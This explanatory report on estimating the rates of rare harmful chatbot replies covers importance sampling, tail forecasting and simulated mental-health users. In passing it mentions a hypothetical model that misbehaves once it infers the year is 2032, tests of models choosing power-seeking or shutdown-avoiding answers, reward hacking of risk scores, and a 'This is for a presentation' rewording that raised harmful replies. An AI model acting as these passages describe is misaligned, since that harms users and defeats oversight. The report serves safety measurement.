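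The standard check for uneven weights, the effective sample size, doesn't catch this. It is (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², which equals the number of hits if their weights are all equal and falls towards 1 if a single weight dominates. In the example, it is near 100 for a test that misses the gentle failures, because the roughly 100 hits have similar weights, but about 1 for a test that finds one. The wrong estimate therefore passes the check, and the effective sample size drops only when the missing failure appears. Yang and colleagues use effective sample size to guide their own method, but they warn that it can stay high while the copy misses an important kind of failure.

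Researchers can also accidentally favour underestimates when they compare methods. The squared relative error, a common score, is 1 for an estimate of zero but 81 for an estimate ten times too high. Yang and colleagues found that, by this score, their estimates improved most on the event they fitted worst, because most of those estimates were too low. They instead measure how many factors of ten an estimate is from the truth, whether it is too high or too low.

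An unbiased estimate is unlikely to be far too high. Because it can't be negative, it has at most a 5% chance of being more than 20 times the true value, since otherwise its average would exceed the true value. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 is therefore good evidence that the true probability is at least 1 in 20,000. No similar rule limits how far an estimate can be too low, which is the more dangerous mistake because a company that claims its model is safe needs an upper limit on the probability. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) objects on similar grounds that Angell and colleagues' method, like its rivals, has no theoretical guarantee of accuracy and so can't certify a model.

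A tester can recover part of the missing guarantee by drawing half of the replies from the original model. No weight can then exceed 2, and a failure that the altered copy misses will turn up as often as in a plain test of half the size. But to rule out an unexpected failure with a probability above 1 in 10,000, the tester would still need 30,000 clean replies from the original, by the rule of three. Importance sampling therefore saves much less work on unexpected failures than on the kinds that the copy reproduces.

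### What researchers have achieved

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a much simpler version of the problem. Their models had one, two or four layers and always chose the most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the prompt. The prompts were strings of random tokens, such as English words or pieces of computer code, and the rare event was the model outputting one particular token next. Wu and Hilton ran about 4 billion prompts of each type to learn the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in 1 billion. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs.

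Importance sampling did best. It beat activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and estimates the chance of the rare output from that distribution's tail. Both methods beat plain sampling.

Activation extrapolation could still outperform importance sampling when no search can find the failure. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did this work, gives the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that yields a chosen hash, so importance sampling would give an estimate of zero, while treating the hash as random gives the right probability. In a talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) described a more worrying case, a model that behaves well until it infers that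 the year is 2032. Testers might never write documents convincing enough to trigger the change, but a method that examines the model's internals might find the mechanism. ARC has since moved to theoretical work on simpler networks, so this possible advantage remains untested on real chatbots.

Angell and colleagues extended importance sampling to whole replies and to harm as scored by a judge model. They used a tenth of the requests to choose how strongly to alter the copy, then drew 1,000 replies per request from the altered copy. For most requests, the results agreed with plain estimates from 10,000 replies. They report that 500 replies were enough for probabilities near 1 in 10,000, so the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than plain sampling.

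The evidence is strongest for somewhat more common failures. At 1 in 1,000, a plain sample of 10,000 contains about 10 harmful replies, which gives a 95% range from roughly half to twice the true value. At 1 in 10,000, it contains one on average, so it is a poor check on another method. Angell and colleagues also excluded requests for which plain sampling found nothing, where an underestimate would be hardest to notice. Some of their estimates are far below 1 in 10,000, including one of 5 in a trillion, and no plain sample could confirm them.

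Yang and colleagues dealt with the checking problem by choosing events whose probability they could calculate in another way. They had a model continue the words "Once upon a time" and estimated the chance that a given token would appear in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step, so they could use even stories without the target token to estimate its chance of appearing. With about a million stories, they could measure probabilities near 1 in 1 billion with a standard error of about 1%. Counting appearances would have taken around 100 billion stories to reach a standard error of 10%.

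Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, trains the altered copy in small steps. Each step makes the event more likely while limiting how far the copy drifts from the original, and the limit tightens when the importance weights become uneven. They tested the method on GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, and on Gemma-2, a Google model with 2.6 billion.

For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in ten-token stories from GPT-2 Small, the method typically needed 349 samples to estimate the probability within a factor of ten 95% of the time, compared with about 87 million for plain sampling. The whole job, mainly training the copy, took about four minutes of computing, while plain sampling took more than four and a half days. For events this rare on GPT-2 Small, the method reduced computing by an average factor of more than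 800 at every story length and level of accuracy reported.

The method did less well on more complicated events. When three given words had to appear in any order, it reduced computing by a factor of 11 at most, partly because these events were also less rare. For the most common combination, which appeared in about 1 story in 150, it needed 146 times as much computing as plain sampling, because training the copy took far longer than drawing more stories. Harmful replies are much more varied than any set of three words, and they are also harder to train for. A tester can make a word more common by raising its probability directly, but has to train for harm using some measurable stand-in. If the stand-in misses gentle failures, the copy will miss them too.

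A tester can also avoid importance weights by blending the original model with an altered copy in several proportions, measuring the failure rate of the blends that fail often, and extrapolating to the pure original. If the failure rate is 10% when the altered copy makes up 60% of the blend, 1% at 40% and 0.1% at 20%, extrapolating along a straight line on a logarithmic scale gives 0.01% for the original model.

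In 2026 this extrapolation approach worked well on Qwen 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The task was to take prompts that had produced no harmful reply in 100 tries and pick out those that would produce at least one in 100,000. Extrapolation did as well as plain sampling with up to 30 times as many replies, and it beat importance sampling. However, the importance sampling in that comparison drew every reply from the fully altered copy, without the blending and tuning that Angell and colleagues use. Sorting prompts is also easier than estimating their probabilities, since the order could be perfect even if every estimate were 100 times too low.

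Extrapolation can miss the same kinds of failure as importance sampling. In the example of the suicidal user, a line fitted to the replies that openly encourage suicide would give an estimate of 1 in 100,000 and miss the gentle failures. Extrapolation also assumes that the line stays straight beyond the measured points. If it bends, more samples will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

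| Method | Rare event | Models | Lowest probability checked | Saving over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | One chosen output token, over random prompts | 1 to 4 layers | 1 in 1 billion | More accurate on the same budget |
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful reply to a fixed prompt | Five open models | About 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times fewer replies |
| Yang and colleagues | Chosen word in a reply to a fixed prompt | GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 | About 1 in 1 billion | Over 800 times less computing on GPT-2 Small, below 1 in 10 million |
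| Extrapolation from blended models | Harmful reply to a fixed prompt | Qwen 3 4B | 1 in 100,000 | Up to 30 times fewer replies for sorting prompts |

We can't rank the methods by their savings. Plain sampling gets worse as events get rarer, so beating it by a factor of 800 at 1 in 10 million may be no harder than beating it by a factor of 20 at 1 in 10,000. Yang and colleagues didn't compare their method with Angell and colleagues' or apply it to harmful replies. Nobody has yet shown that an estimate of a harmful-reply rate near 1 in 1 billion is correct.

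### Judges, access and the choice of prompt

All these methods estimate how often a judge would label a reply harmful, which may differ from how often replies are harmful. If the true probability is 1 in 1 million and the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 10,000, even a perfect estimator will give an answer about 100 times too high. Rarer events require a more accurate judge because the same rate of false flags inflates the estimate by a larger factor. If the judge misses half of the harmful replies but flags no harmless ones, the answer will be half the true value.

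Such errors could have inflated Angell and colleagues' count of requests that drew at least one harmful reply. Their judge scored more than 3 million replies per model, and a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would have made 63% of the requests look dangerous even for a model that never failed. But only 17.9% of Olmo-3-7B's requests had any flagged reply, so the false alarm rate on its replies was probably no higher than about 1 in 50,000. At that rate, false alarms could explain only a small part of Llama's 74%, unless the judge made many more mistakes on Llama's replies than on Olmo's.

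Importance sampling also requires the probability of every token under both models, and usually the ability to alter one of them. A company has this access to its own model, but a regulator or outside researcher who can only send messages and read replies does not. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method for such outsiders that estimates the chance of reaching each of a series of increasingly severe levels. If a tenth of replies reach the first level, a tenth of those reach the second, and so on, then the probability of reaching the fourth is 1 in 10,000, but the tester only has to estimate a one-in-ten chance at each level. The method needs a score that rises gradually towards the catastrophe, so it would not work on a model that goes straight from perfect replies to terrible ones with nothing in between.

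*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that uses the original model, so there is no need to train or choose an altered copy. It pauses the model partway through its replies and draws more samples from the beginnings that look most likely to end in harm. Liu, Didier and colleagues report that this is more efficient and reliable than plain sampling on safety tasks, including with large modern models. The method still relies on recognising dangerous beginnings, so if a harmful reply starts out exactly like a good one, the extra samples will go elsewhere.

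Most of the other evidence comes from small models that answer a single message directly. Model size may matter, since Yang and colleagues needed about four times as many samples on Gemma-2 as on GPT-2 Small for comparable events. Many current chatbots also write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Angell and colleagues show how to extend their formula to cover this reasoning, but the weight then includes a ratio for every token of the reasoning as well as the answer, which makes collapse more likely. A conversation with many turns adds more tokens and requires a model of how the user would respond.

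An estimate for one prompt may not hold for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues used Grok-3 to reword each of 309 requests in 25 ways, without trying to make them more likely to draw harmful replies. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from 0.02% to 45% with the worst rewording. Choosing the highest of 25 uncertain estimates exaggerates such differences, so they checked 100 of the requests by plain sampling, with 100 replies each. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the worst rewordings.

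The running service's failure rate of 1 in 10,000 in risky contexts is therefore consistent with very different situations. Every risky prompt might have that same probability of failure, in which case importance sampling on a few of them would measure it well. Or 1 risky prompt in 5,000 might fail half the time while the rest never fail. A tester who examined 300 prompts would have a 94% chance of missing every prompt that fails, and would then correctly report a rate of zero for each prompt tested. Angell and colleagues also use their estimates to forecast the worst cases among prompts they haven't tested, but the forecast requires a sample that resembles the prompts users will send.

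## Forecasting the worst prompts in a large deployment from a small test

A test of a few thousand prompts will usually miss the ones on which a model fails most often, because such prompts are rare. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to estimate how often the model would fail on the missing prompts. The method extrapolates from the pattern among the worst prompts in the test to a much larger number of prompts.

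### Why larger deployments contain worse prompts

The running service has a million risky conversations a week. Each counts as one prompt, which includes everything before the model's reply. The model gives a harmful reply to 1 in 10,000 prompts on average, but some prompts are much more dangerous than others. In a hypothetical breakdown, the worst 1% of prompts each have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 1,000, and together they produce 50 of the week's 100 harmful replies.

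A random test of 1,000 prompts would include about ten from that worst 1%, and the worst of the ten might produce a failure 1 time in 100. A week of real use contains a thousand times as many prompts, so even a type of prompt that comes up once in a million conversations will probably appear. The worst prompt in that week is therefore likely to be much worse than any in the test.

If the tester drew only one reply to each of the 1,000 prompts, they would have a 90% chance of seeing no harmful replies. The forecast therefore starts from each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a reply to that prompt is harmful.

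### The forecast step by step

The tester first estimates the elicitation probability *p* of every prompt in the test. Importance sampling can reduce the compute this takes. The tester can also stop early on prompts that look safe, because the forecast uses only the ten most dangerous prompts. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided sampling by measuring the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model.

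The next step converts each probability to a score:

*ψ = −ln(−ln p)*

A probability of 1 in 1,000 has a score of −1.93, 1 in 100 has −1.53, and 1 in 2 has 0.37. The double logarithm spreads out small probabilities and keeps the forecast below 100%, however far the tester extrapolates.

The tester then ranks the scores and estimates the survival probability *S* for each of the top ten, which is the share of all prompts that would score higher. For the *i*-th highest of *m* scores, the usual estimate is *i*/(*m* + 1). In a test of 1,000 prompts, that is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth. Ordinary least squares gives the line that best fits these ten points:

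*ln S = aψ + b*

To forecast the worst of *n* prompts, the tester solves *S* = 1/*n* for the score, which gives *ψ* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and converts that score back to a probability.

Suppose that in the service's test the worst prompt fails 1 time in 100, the tenth-worst fails 1 time in 1,000, and the others lie on a straight line between them. Then *a* is −5.68 and *b* is −15.58, and the score rises by about 0.41 with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

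| Number of prompts | Score of the worst prompt | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (the test) | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −1.12 | 5% |
| 100,000 | −0.72 | 13% |
| 1 million (a week of use) | −0.31 | 26% |

The worst prompt of the week is forecast to fail about a quarter of the time, although no prompt in the test failed more than 1% of the time.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest and lowest values in large samples, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Averages of large samples usually follow a bell curve, whatever the original data looked like. Similarly, if the distribution of the maximum approaches a fixed shape as the sample grows, that shape must be one of three. In the tail of one of these, the Gumbel distribution, each equal increase in score cuts the share of prompts above it by the same factor, which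 produces a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The other two shapes apply when extreme values are more common than that, or when the values have a hard upper limit.

The theory doesn't determine which shape a chatbot's scores will take. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with training, where a model's prediction error falls as a power of the amount of training. They compare searching more prompts for the worst one to training for longer, and so expect −ln *p* for the worst prompt to fall as a power of the number of prompts. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but we need tests to find out whether it works.

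Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths to predict how cold the water is further down. The comparison also shows how the method could fail. Many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and readings taken above that layer don't show the drop.

### Three measures of risk

Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among *n* prompts, which is 26% in the example. The forecast is the level that 1 prompt in *n* exceeds on average, so even if the line were perfect, the actual worst prompt would exceed the forecast 63% of the time.

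Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold. The tester finds it by reading the same line in the other direction, from probability to share of prompts. For a threshold of 10%, the line gives 1 prompt in 51,000, or about 20 prompts a week.

Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful reply when each of the *n* prompts gets a single reply:

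*aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)*

The probability of at least one failure is about 10% for 1,000 of the service's risky prompts, 63% for 10,000 and nearly 100% for the million it receives in a week. For the weekly million, the expected number of failures, 100, is more useful than the probability. Jones and colleagues found in their tests that aggregate risk can also be high when no single prompt is very dangerous.

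The single worst prompt has little effect on the overall harm rate, since it adds only a quarter of a harmful reply a week on average. It matters much more if users can find and share it, because 10,000 people who copied it would receive about 2,600 harmful replies.

### How accurate the forecasts were in 2025

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and their two base models. Newer models have since replaced all four. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, another model wrote 100,000 prompts designed to draw out the answer. They divided these prompts into small test sets and large "deployment" sets, then compared the forecast for each deployment set with what that set contained.

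Forecasts of the worst-query risk in 90,000 prompts, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the worst-query tests, which used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast 10,000 to 90,000, the figure was 72%. The tests also included a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

| Quantity forecast | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, log-normal fit |
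|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Factor of 47 | Factor of 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | Factor of 19 | Factor of 330 |

The line is clearly more accurate than the bell curve, but its forecasts were still off by a factor of 47 on average. Since 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test prompts to a factor of about 20 with 1,000.

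The line's forecasts of worst-query risk were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. A perfect line would be too low 63% of the time, so the line tended to overestimate the risk, which is the safer error for a company deciding whether to release a model.

The probability of one fixed sentence is a poor measure of harm, because a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted the replies that contained a key term. The average forecasting error fell to a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for assuming that the worst prompt in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test. This is encouraging, but 500 replies are too few to measure a probability much below 1 in 500, so the experiment covered only fairly common failures.

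The method also worked for prompts that weren't attacks. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet thousands of different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer writes for a model, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The method's forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing the bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit.

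### Forecasts for reworded prompts

Angell and colleagues made a simpler forecast from their importance sampling estimates. If a share *F* of the test prompts have an elicitation probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts will exceed it is 1 − *Fⁿ*. For example, if 1 test prompt in 1,000 is above the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts will be too.

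They checked this on the 7,725 rewordings they had made of 309 harmful requests. They used a random 30% as the test and the other 70% as the deployment, and the forecasts matched the results well. This was a much easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted, because the deployment was only 2.3 times as large as the test. The random split also put versions of practically every request in both sets, so the experiment shows that the method can forecast results for new wordings of familiar requests, but doesn't show that it can do so for new requests. The formula also can't predict anything worse than the worst test prompt, because *F* is 1 above that level, which makes the forecast zero.

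Phi-4 was as sensitive to wording as Llama and Qwen. For one question about belittling someone for their gender, the worst rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. In the check by plain sampling, which doesn't rely on such tiny estimates, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful reply to 5% of the original requests and to 31% of their worst rewordings. So a test set with one tidy version of each request may have a very different tail from the same requests typed by thousands of users.

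### Later tests and the causes of error

The line did worse in a test on newer models. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used 85,601 real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, for eleven open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families. With 44 test prompts, the forecasts were too low for every model, by factors ranging from 5 to 246. Larger models were not consistently easier to forecast.

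This was a harsh test. It used Jones and colleagues' smallest test set, 100 prompts, and the factors of 5 to 246 are median errors at the deployment size that gave the worst result for each model. An offensive first word is also a weak stand-in for harm. But forecasts from larger test sets were also wrong. On a similar measure for the smallest Qwen3 model, forecasts for a deployment ten times the size of the test were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. A company therefore can't correct the forecasts by always adding the same margin.

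Schwarzer and Niekum attribute the errors partly to chance. Ten scores give only a rough estimate of the slope, even if the true tail is straight, and the estimate could easily be off by a third. In the running example, an error of that size would change the forecast from 26% to 13% or 40%. With ten points, chance tends to make forecasts too high on average. The tail may also bend beyond the range of the test, which can make the forecast too high or too low.

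The most dangerous error comes from a kind of prompt that the test doesn't contain. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the service's risky conversations involves an unusual delusion that the model confirms 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none of them, in which case the line through the other prompts wouldn't change. It would predict one prompt with an elicitation probability above 50% about every 47 weeks. There would actually be 100 every week, and they would add 90 harmful replies to the existing 100. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecasting method can solve this if the common prompts carry little information about the rare ones.

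The method also assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past use or a small trial release, but note that attackers adapt to a model and users find new uses for it. A close match on ordinary prompts isn't enough, because Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst prompts.

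The proposed remedy is to train the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a small Qwen3 model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. On the toxic WildChat prompts, the first attempts ruined the model's ordinary replies, turning some into strings of asterisks. A gentler version kept nearly all replies normal and cut the squared error by a factor of about 3. However, a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

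Researchers have applied related methods to other questions. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how many harmful requests will eventually succeed if an attacker keeps repeating them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* measures how often two more recent commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, give excessively long replies to artificial prompts built from random numbers. Its probabilities apply only to those prompts, and it doesn't test the straight-line forecast.

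### When a factor of ten is close enough

Suppose a company won't release a model if the worst prompt in a week of use would fail more than 1 time in 100, since users could share such a prompt. Suppose also that its forecast could be off by up to a factor of ten. If the forecast is 1 in 100,000, the true value is between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10,000, and the model passes comfortably. If the forecast is 1 in 300, the true value is between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 30, so the company needs a larger test to tell whether the model passes.

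Even in the comfortable case, the margin for error may be too small. A forecast of 1 in 100,000 leaves room for a 1,000-fold error, but some forecasts in the 2025 tests were off by more than that.

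## Simulating users and weighting the results back to the real population

To test whole conversations before release, testers have a second language model play the user. A fixed prompt can't show how a conversation develops, because what the user writes next depends on the chatbot's reply. Someone who suspects the neighbours of spying will probably respond differently if the chatbot agrees that they may be than if it gently expresses doubt.

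### How testers build a simulated conversation

The tester starts with a profile, which describes who the user is, what troubles them and how openly they talk about it. A language model called the user simulator gets this profile as its instructions and writes the user's messages. The target model, the chatbot being tested, answers each one. When the conversation ends, an automated judge scores it against a written standard.

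VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, is a simple example. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design, in which clinicians wrote ten profiles, ranging from users with no suicidal thoughts to users in acute danger. Each profile is used in five conversations. The judge scores the chatbot on five questions, such as whether it noticed the risk and whether it asked about it directly.

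Crises are rare in real use, so testers give most of their simulated users a serious problem. If a tester simulated 10,000 conversations in the same proportions as real use, only about ten would involve a crisis. If the chatbot failed in 1 in 10,000 crisis conversations, the tester would have a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. Simulating 10,000 crisis conversations instead would raise that chance to 63%.

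### Weighting by type of user

A test made up mostly of crises will show a much higher failure rate than the service really has. To correct for this, the tester calculates a separate failure rate for each type of user and weights it by how common that type is:

*overall rate = Σ (type's share of real conversations) × (failure rate with that type)*

This is the same as weighting each simulated conversation by its type's share of real conversations divided by that type's share of test conversations. It is importance sampling again, applied to users instead of replies.

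A second hypothetical service also has a billion conversations a week, and 0.01% of them are with people in acute crisis. A tester simulates 10,000 conversations with users in crisis and 10,000 with everyone else. Statisticians call each group a stratum.

| Stratum | Share of real conversations | Failures in simulation | Contribution to the overall rate | Harmful replies a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
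| Users in crisis | 0.01% | 20 of 10,000 | 2 in 10 million | 200 |
| Everyone else | 99.99% | 0 of 10,000 | Below 3 in 10,000 | Below 300,000 |

The unweighted failure rate is 20 in 20,000, or 1 in 1,000, which is 5,000 times the crisis group's weighted contribution of 2 in 10 million. The tester can't report either number as the overall rate. Zero failures in 10,000 conversations only shows, by the rule of three, that the other users' failure rate is below 3 in 10,000, and those users have nearly all the real conversations. The upper bound on the overall rate is therefore also about 3 in 10,000, and almost all of it comes from the group with no failures in the test.

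More simulated crises would not lower this bound. To bring the bound for ordinary users down to 2 in 10 million, the tester would need 15 million simulated conversations with them and no failures. A single failure among the current 10,000 conversations with ordinary users would raise the estimated overall rate from 2 in 10 million to about 1 in 10,000.

The company could rule out most of the 300,000 by arguing that the event's definition requires a user in crisis, which excludes someone asking for a recipe. This only works if the crisis share covers every crisis, including those the company's classifiers miss. If they miss one crisis for every four they find, hidden crises make up another 0.0025% of conversations. If the model also overlooks these crises and fails in 10% of them, they add 25 harmful replies per 10 million conversations, or 2,500 a week, compared with 200 from the crises the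 company knows about.

Hidden crises do occur. Stamatis and colleagues describe a user of the mental health chatbot Ash who invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. Ash's safety classifier did not react when the user later wrote only in the code. A simulator that plays users who state their problem openly would never produce such a conversation.

The estimate of the crisis share can also be wrong. If crises make up 0.05% of conversations instead of 0.01%, the crisis group contributes 10 harmful replies per 10 million conversations, or 1,000 a week. If they make up 0.002%, it contributes 40 a week. A fivefold error in the share causes a fivefold error in the contribution, and running more simulations doesn't reduce it. Chance variation in the 20 failures has a smaller effect, with a 95% range of about 120 to 310 harmful replies a week.

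Such errors are easy to make because the share has to come from live traffic, where detectors make mistakes, and has to use the same denominator as the failure rate. OpenAI's figures for suicidal planning or intent, for example, are shares of weekly users and of messages, so neither can be used as a share of conversations.

Weighting by type also assumes that the simulated users within each type resemble the real ones. Stamatis and colleagues ran Ash on a published set of prompts about suicide and self-harm, and it replied harmfully to 0.4% of them. When they added the sentence "This is for a presentation" to the prompts, the figure rose to 10.0%. If half of simulated users phrased their requests this way, the failure rate would be 5.2%. If only a tenth did, which might be closer to real use, it would be about 1.4%.

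### Weighting whole conversations

In theory, a tester could correct for unrealistic messages as well as for the mix of users. For each message, the tester would divide the probability that a real user would write it at that point in the conversation by the probability that the simulator would. The conversation's weight would be the product of these ratios. The target model's replies would not affect the weight, since the same model produces them in both cases.

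The product becomes unstable as conversations get longer, for the same reason that importance weights collapse in long replies. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio varies independently from message to message, with a standard deviation of *σ*. After *T* user messages, *n* weighted conversations are worth only about

*n × e^(−Tσ²)*

unweighted ones. If the ratio typically varies by a factor of 1.6, *σ* is about 0.5. In that case, 10,000 conversations with 10 user messages each are worth about 820, and with 20 messages each they are worth 67. At 50 messages, they are worth less than one.

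The tester would also have to know how likely a real user is to write a given message, which nobody can look up. A model trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones could estimate the ratio, but its errors would multiply too. A more practical approach is to weight only by type of user and make the simulator as realistic as possible, so that the remaining correction is small.

### Transluce's evaluation

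The largest independent simulation of mental health crises so far comes from Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems. In August 2026 it published more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model variants that were released between May 2024 and July 2026. The simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the other half are more exploratory.

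The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce also found almost no cases in which newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide.

The remaining problems mostly arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing whose details suggested it was about the user's own suicide, and occasionally with farewell notes. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, says in Axios' *Study* (2026) that models aren't good at detecting this kind of distress and still help with the task. A company could easily leave these hidden crises out of its crisis share.

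Transluce obtained anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support. It used this information to make its simulated users more realistic and, along with human labelling and automated checks, to validate the simulators and judges. It has also published a dataset describing this real use, so outsiders can compare it with the simulations. This comparison is a better check than asking whether a conversation sounds plausible, although the two companies supplied the data about their own users. Transluce has disclosed the terms of its agreements with them.

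Every simulated user was in crisis, and Transluce designed many of them as difficult edge cases, so the test's percentages would not be deployment rates even if the users were perfectly realistic. If 1 in 100,000 of the running service's conversations, or 10,000 a week, involved a user like those in the test, a model that reinforced the delusion 2% of the time would do so 200 times a week, and one with a 36% rate would do so 3,600 times. Nobody knows the real share of such conversations, and ordinary cases may be easier for a model to handle than edge cases.

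Each model variant also has few conversations, about 650 if the 50,000 are split evenly. If none of a variant's 650 conversations contained an endorsement of suicide, the upper bound on the rate of such conversations would still be about 1 in 220, even for Transluce's own mix of users. The bound would be higher if we counted only the suicidal users, and higher still because each variant's conversations reuse the same 157 profiles.

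The evaluation gives much better evidence about the difference between models, because every model was tested with the same simulated users. A fall from at least 69% to at most 36% is too large to be due to chance. However, Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, because the companies had removed them from their consumer apps. Those apps had other safeguards and instructions, so the models may have behaved differently with real users. For models still available both ways, Transluce found that the apps were generally no safer, apart from their crisis-resource banners.

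### SIM-VAIL, VERA-MH and SimAI

A smaller study, *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), used a test called SIM-VAIL to examine how risk develops during a conversation. Its 30 simulated users covered every combination of five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis and depression, and six things a user might want, such as having a belief confirmed or getting permission for something dangerous. Each user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, which gave 810 conversations of at most ten turns.

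In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), the judge scored every turn, and its scores for concerning behaviour tended to rise as the conversations went on, most steeply with users in mania or psychosis. The danger often came from replies that would be kind in another context. For example, when a chatbot reassures someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder that their hands are clean, they learn to ask again for the relief and keep checking, a pattern that a single-message test would miss.

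SIM-VAIL is a stress test, so its scores can't be used directly in the weighting formula. The model that plays the user has instructions to probe for failures, and it can end the conversation once it has found one. Three repeats are also too few to catch rare failures.

The results show that weights can affect even a ranking of chatbots, because the chatbots differed in which users they handled badly. For instance, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 did markedly worse with mania. Suppose chatbot A fails 10% of manic users and 2% of depressed users, while chatbot B fails 5% and 4%. In a test with equal numbers of each group, A fails 6% of the time and B 4.5%, so B looks safer. But if nine out of ten real users in these two groups are depressed, A is safer, failing 2.8% of the time compared with 4.1% for B.

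Work on VERA-MH has concentrated on whether its judge is reliable. In an early trial, the judge's scores matched those of individual clinicians only 41% to 60% of the time, depending on the question, and the judge tended to be too lenient. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested a revised version on 90 conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the judge and the clinicians' consensus. The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, which developed the test.

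The simulated users did less well, with clinicians giving mixed ratings to their realism and to how well they conveyed the intended level of risk. In one of the 90 conversations, the model playing the user refused the role. One refusal hardly affects a test of this size, but if simulators refuse the most disturbing roles most often, a larger test would be missing the worst conversations. Belli and colleagues also acknowledge that ten profiles can't represent everyone who seeks help from a chatbot, and the profiles included no young people.

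*SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to make simulated users more varied. It starts from 516 published psychotherapy cases. For each patient, one model draws a network of causes in which, for instance, anxiety leads to avoidance and avoidance to isolation. A second model uses this network to play the patient, with some of the links hidden at first so that they can emerge during the conversation. Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients and gave SimAI higher average ratings for authenticity than the alternatives.

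SimAI's patients also varied more from one run to the next than those of three earlier simulators. Variety makes a test more likely to include an unusual kind of user, but it doesn't put users in the right proportions. The cases come from people in therapy, and Li and colleagues trained the simulator on artificial conversations with a therapist. Belli and colleagues point out that people are often much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist.

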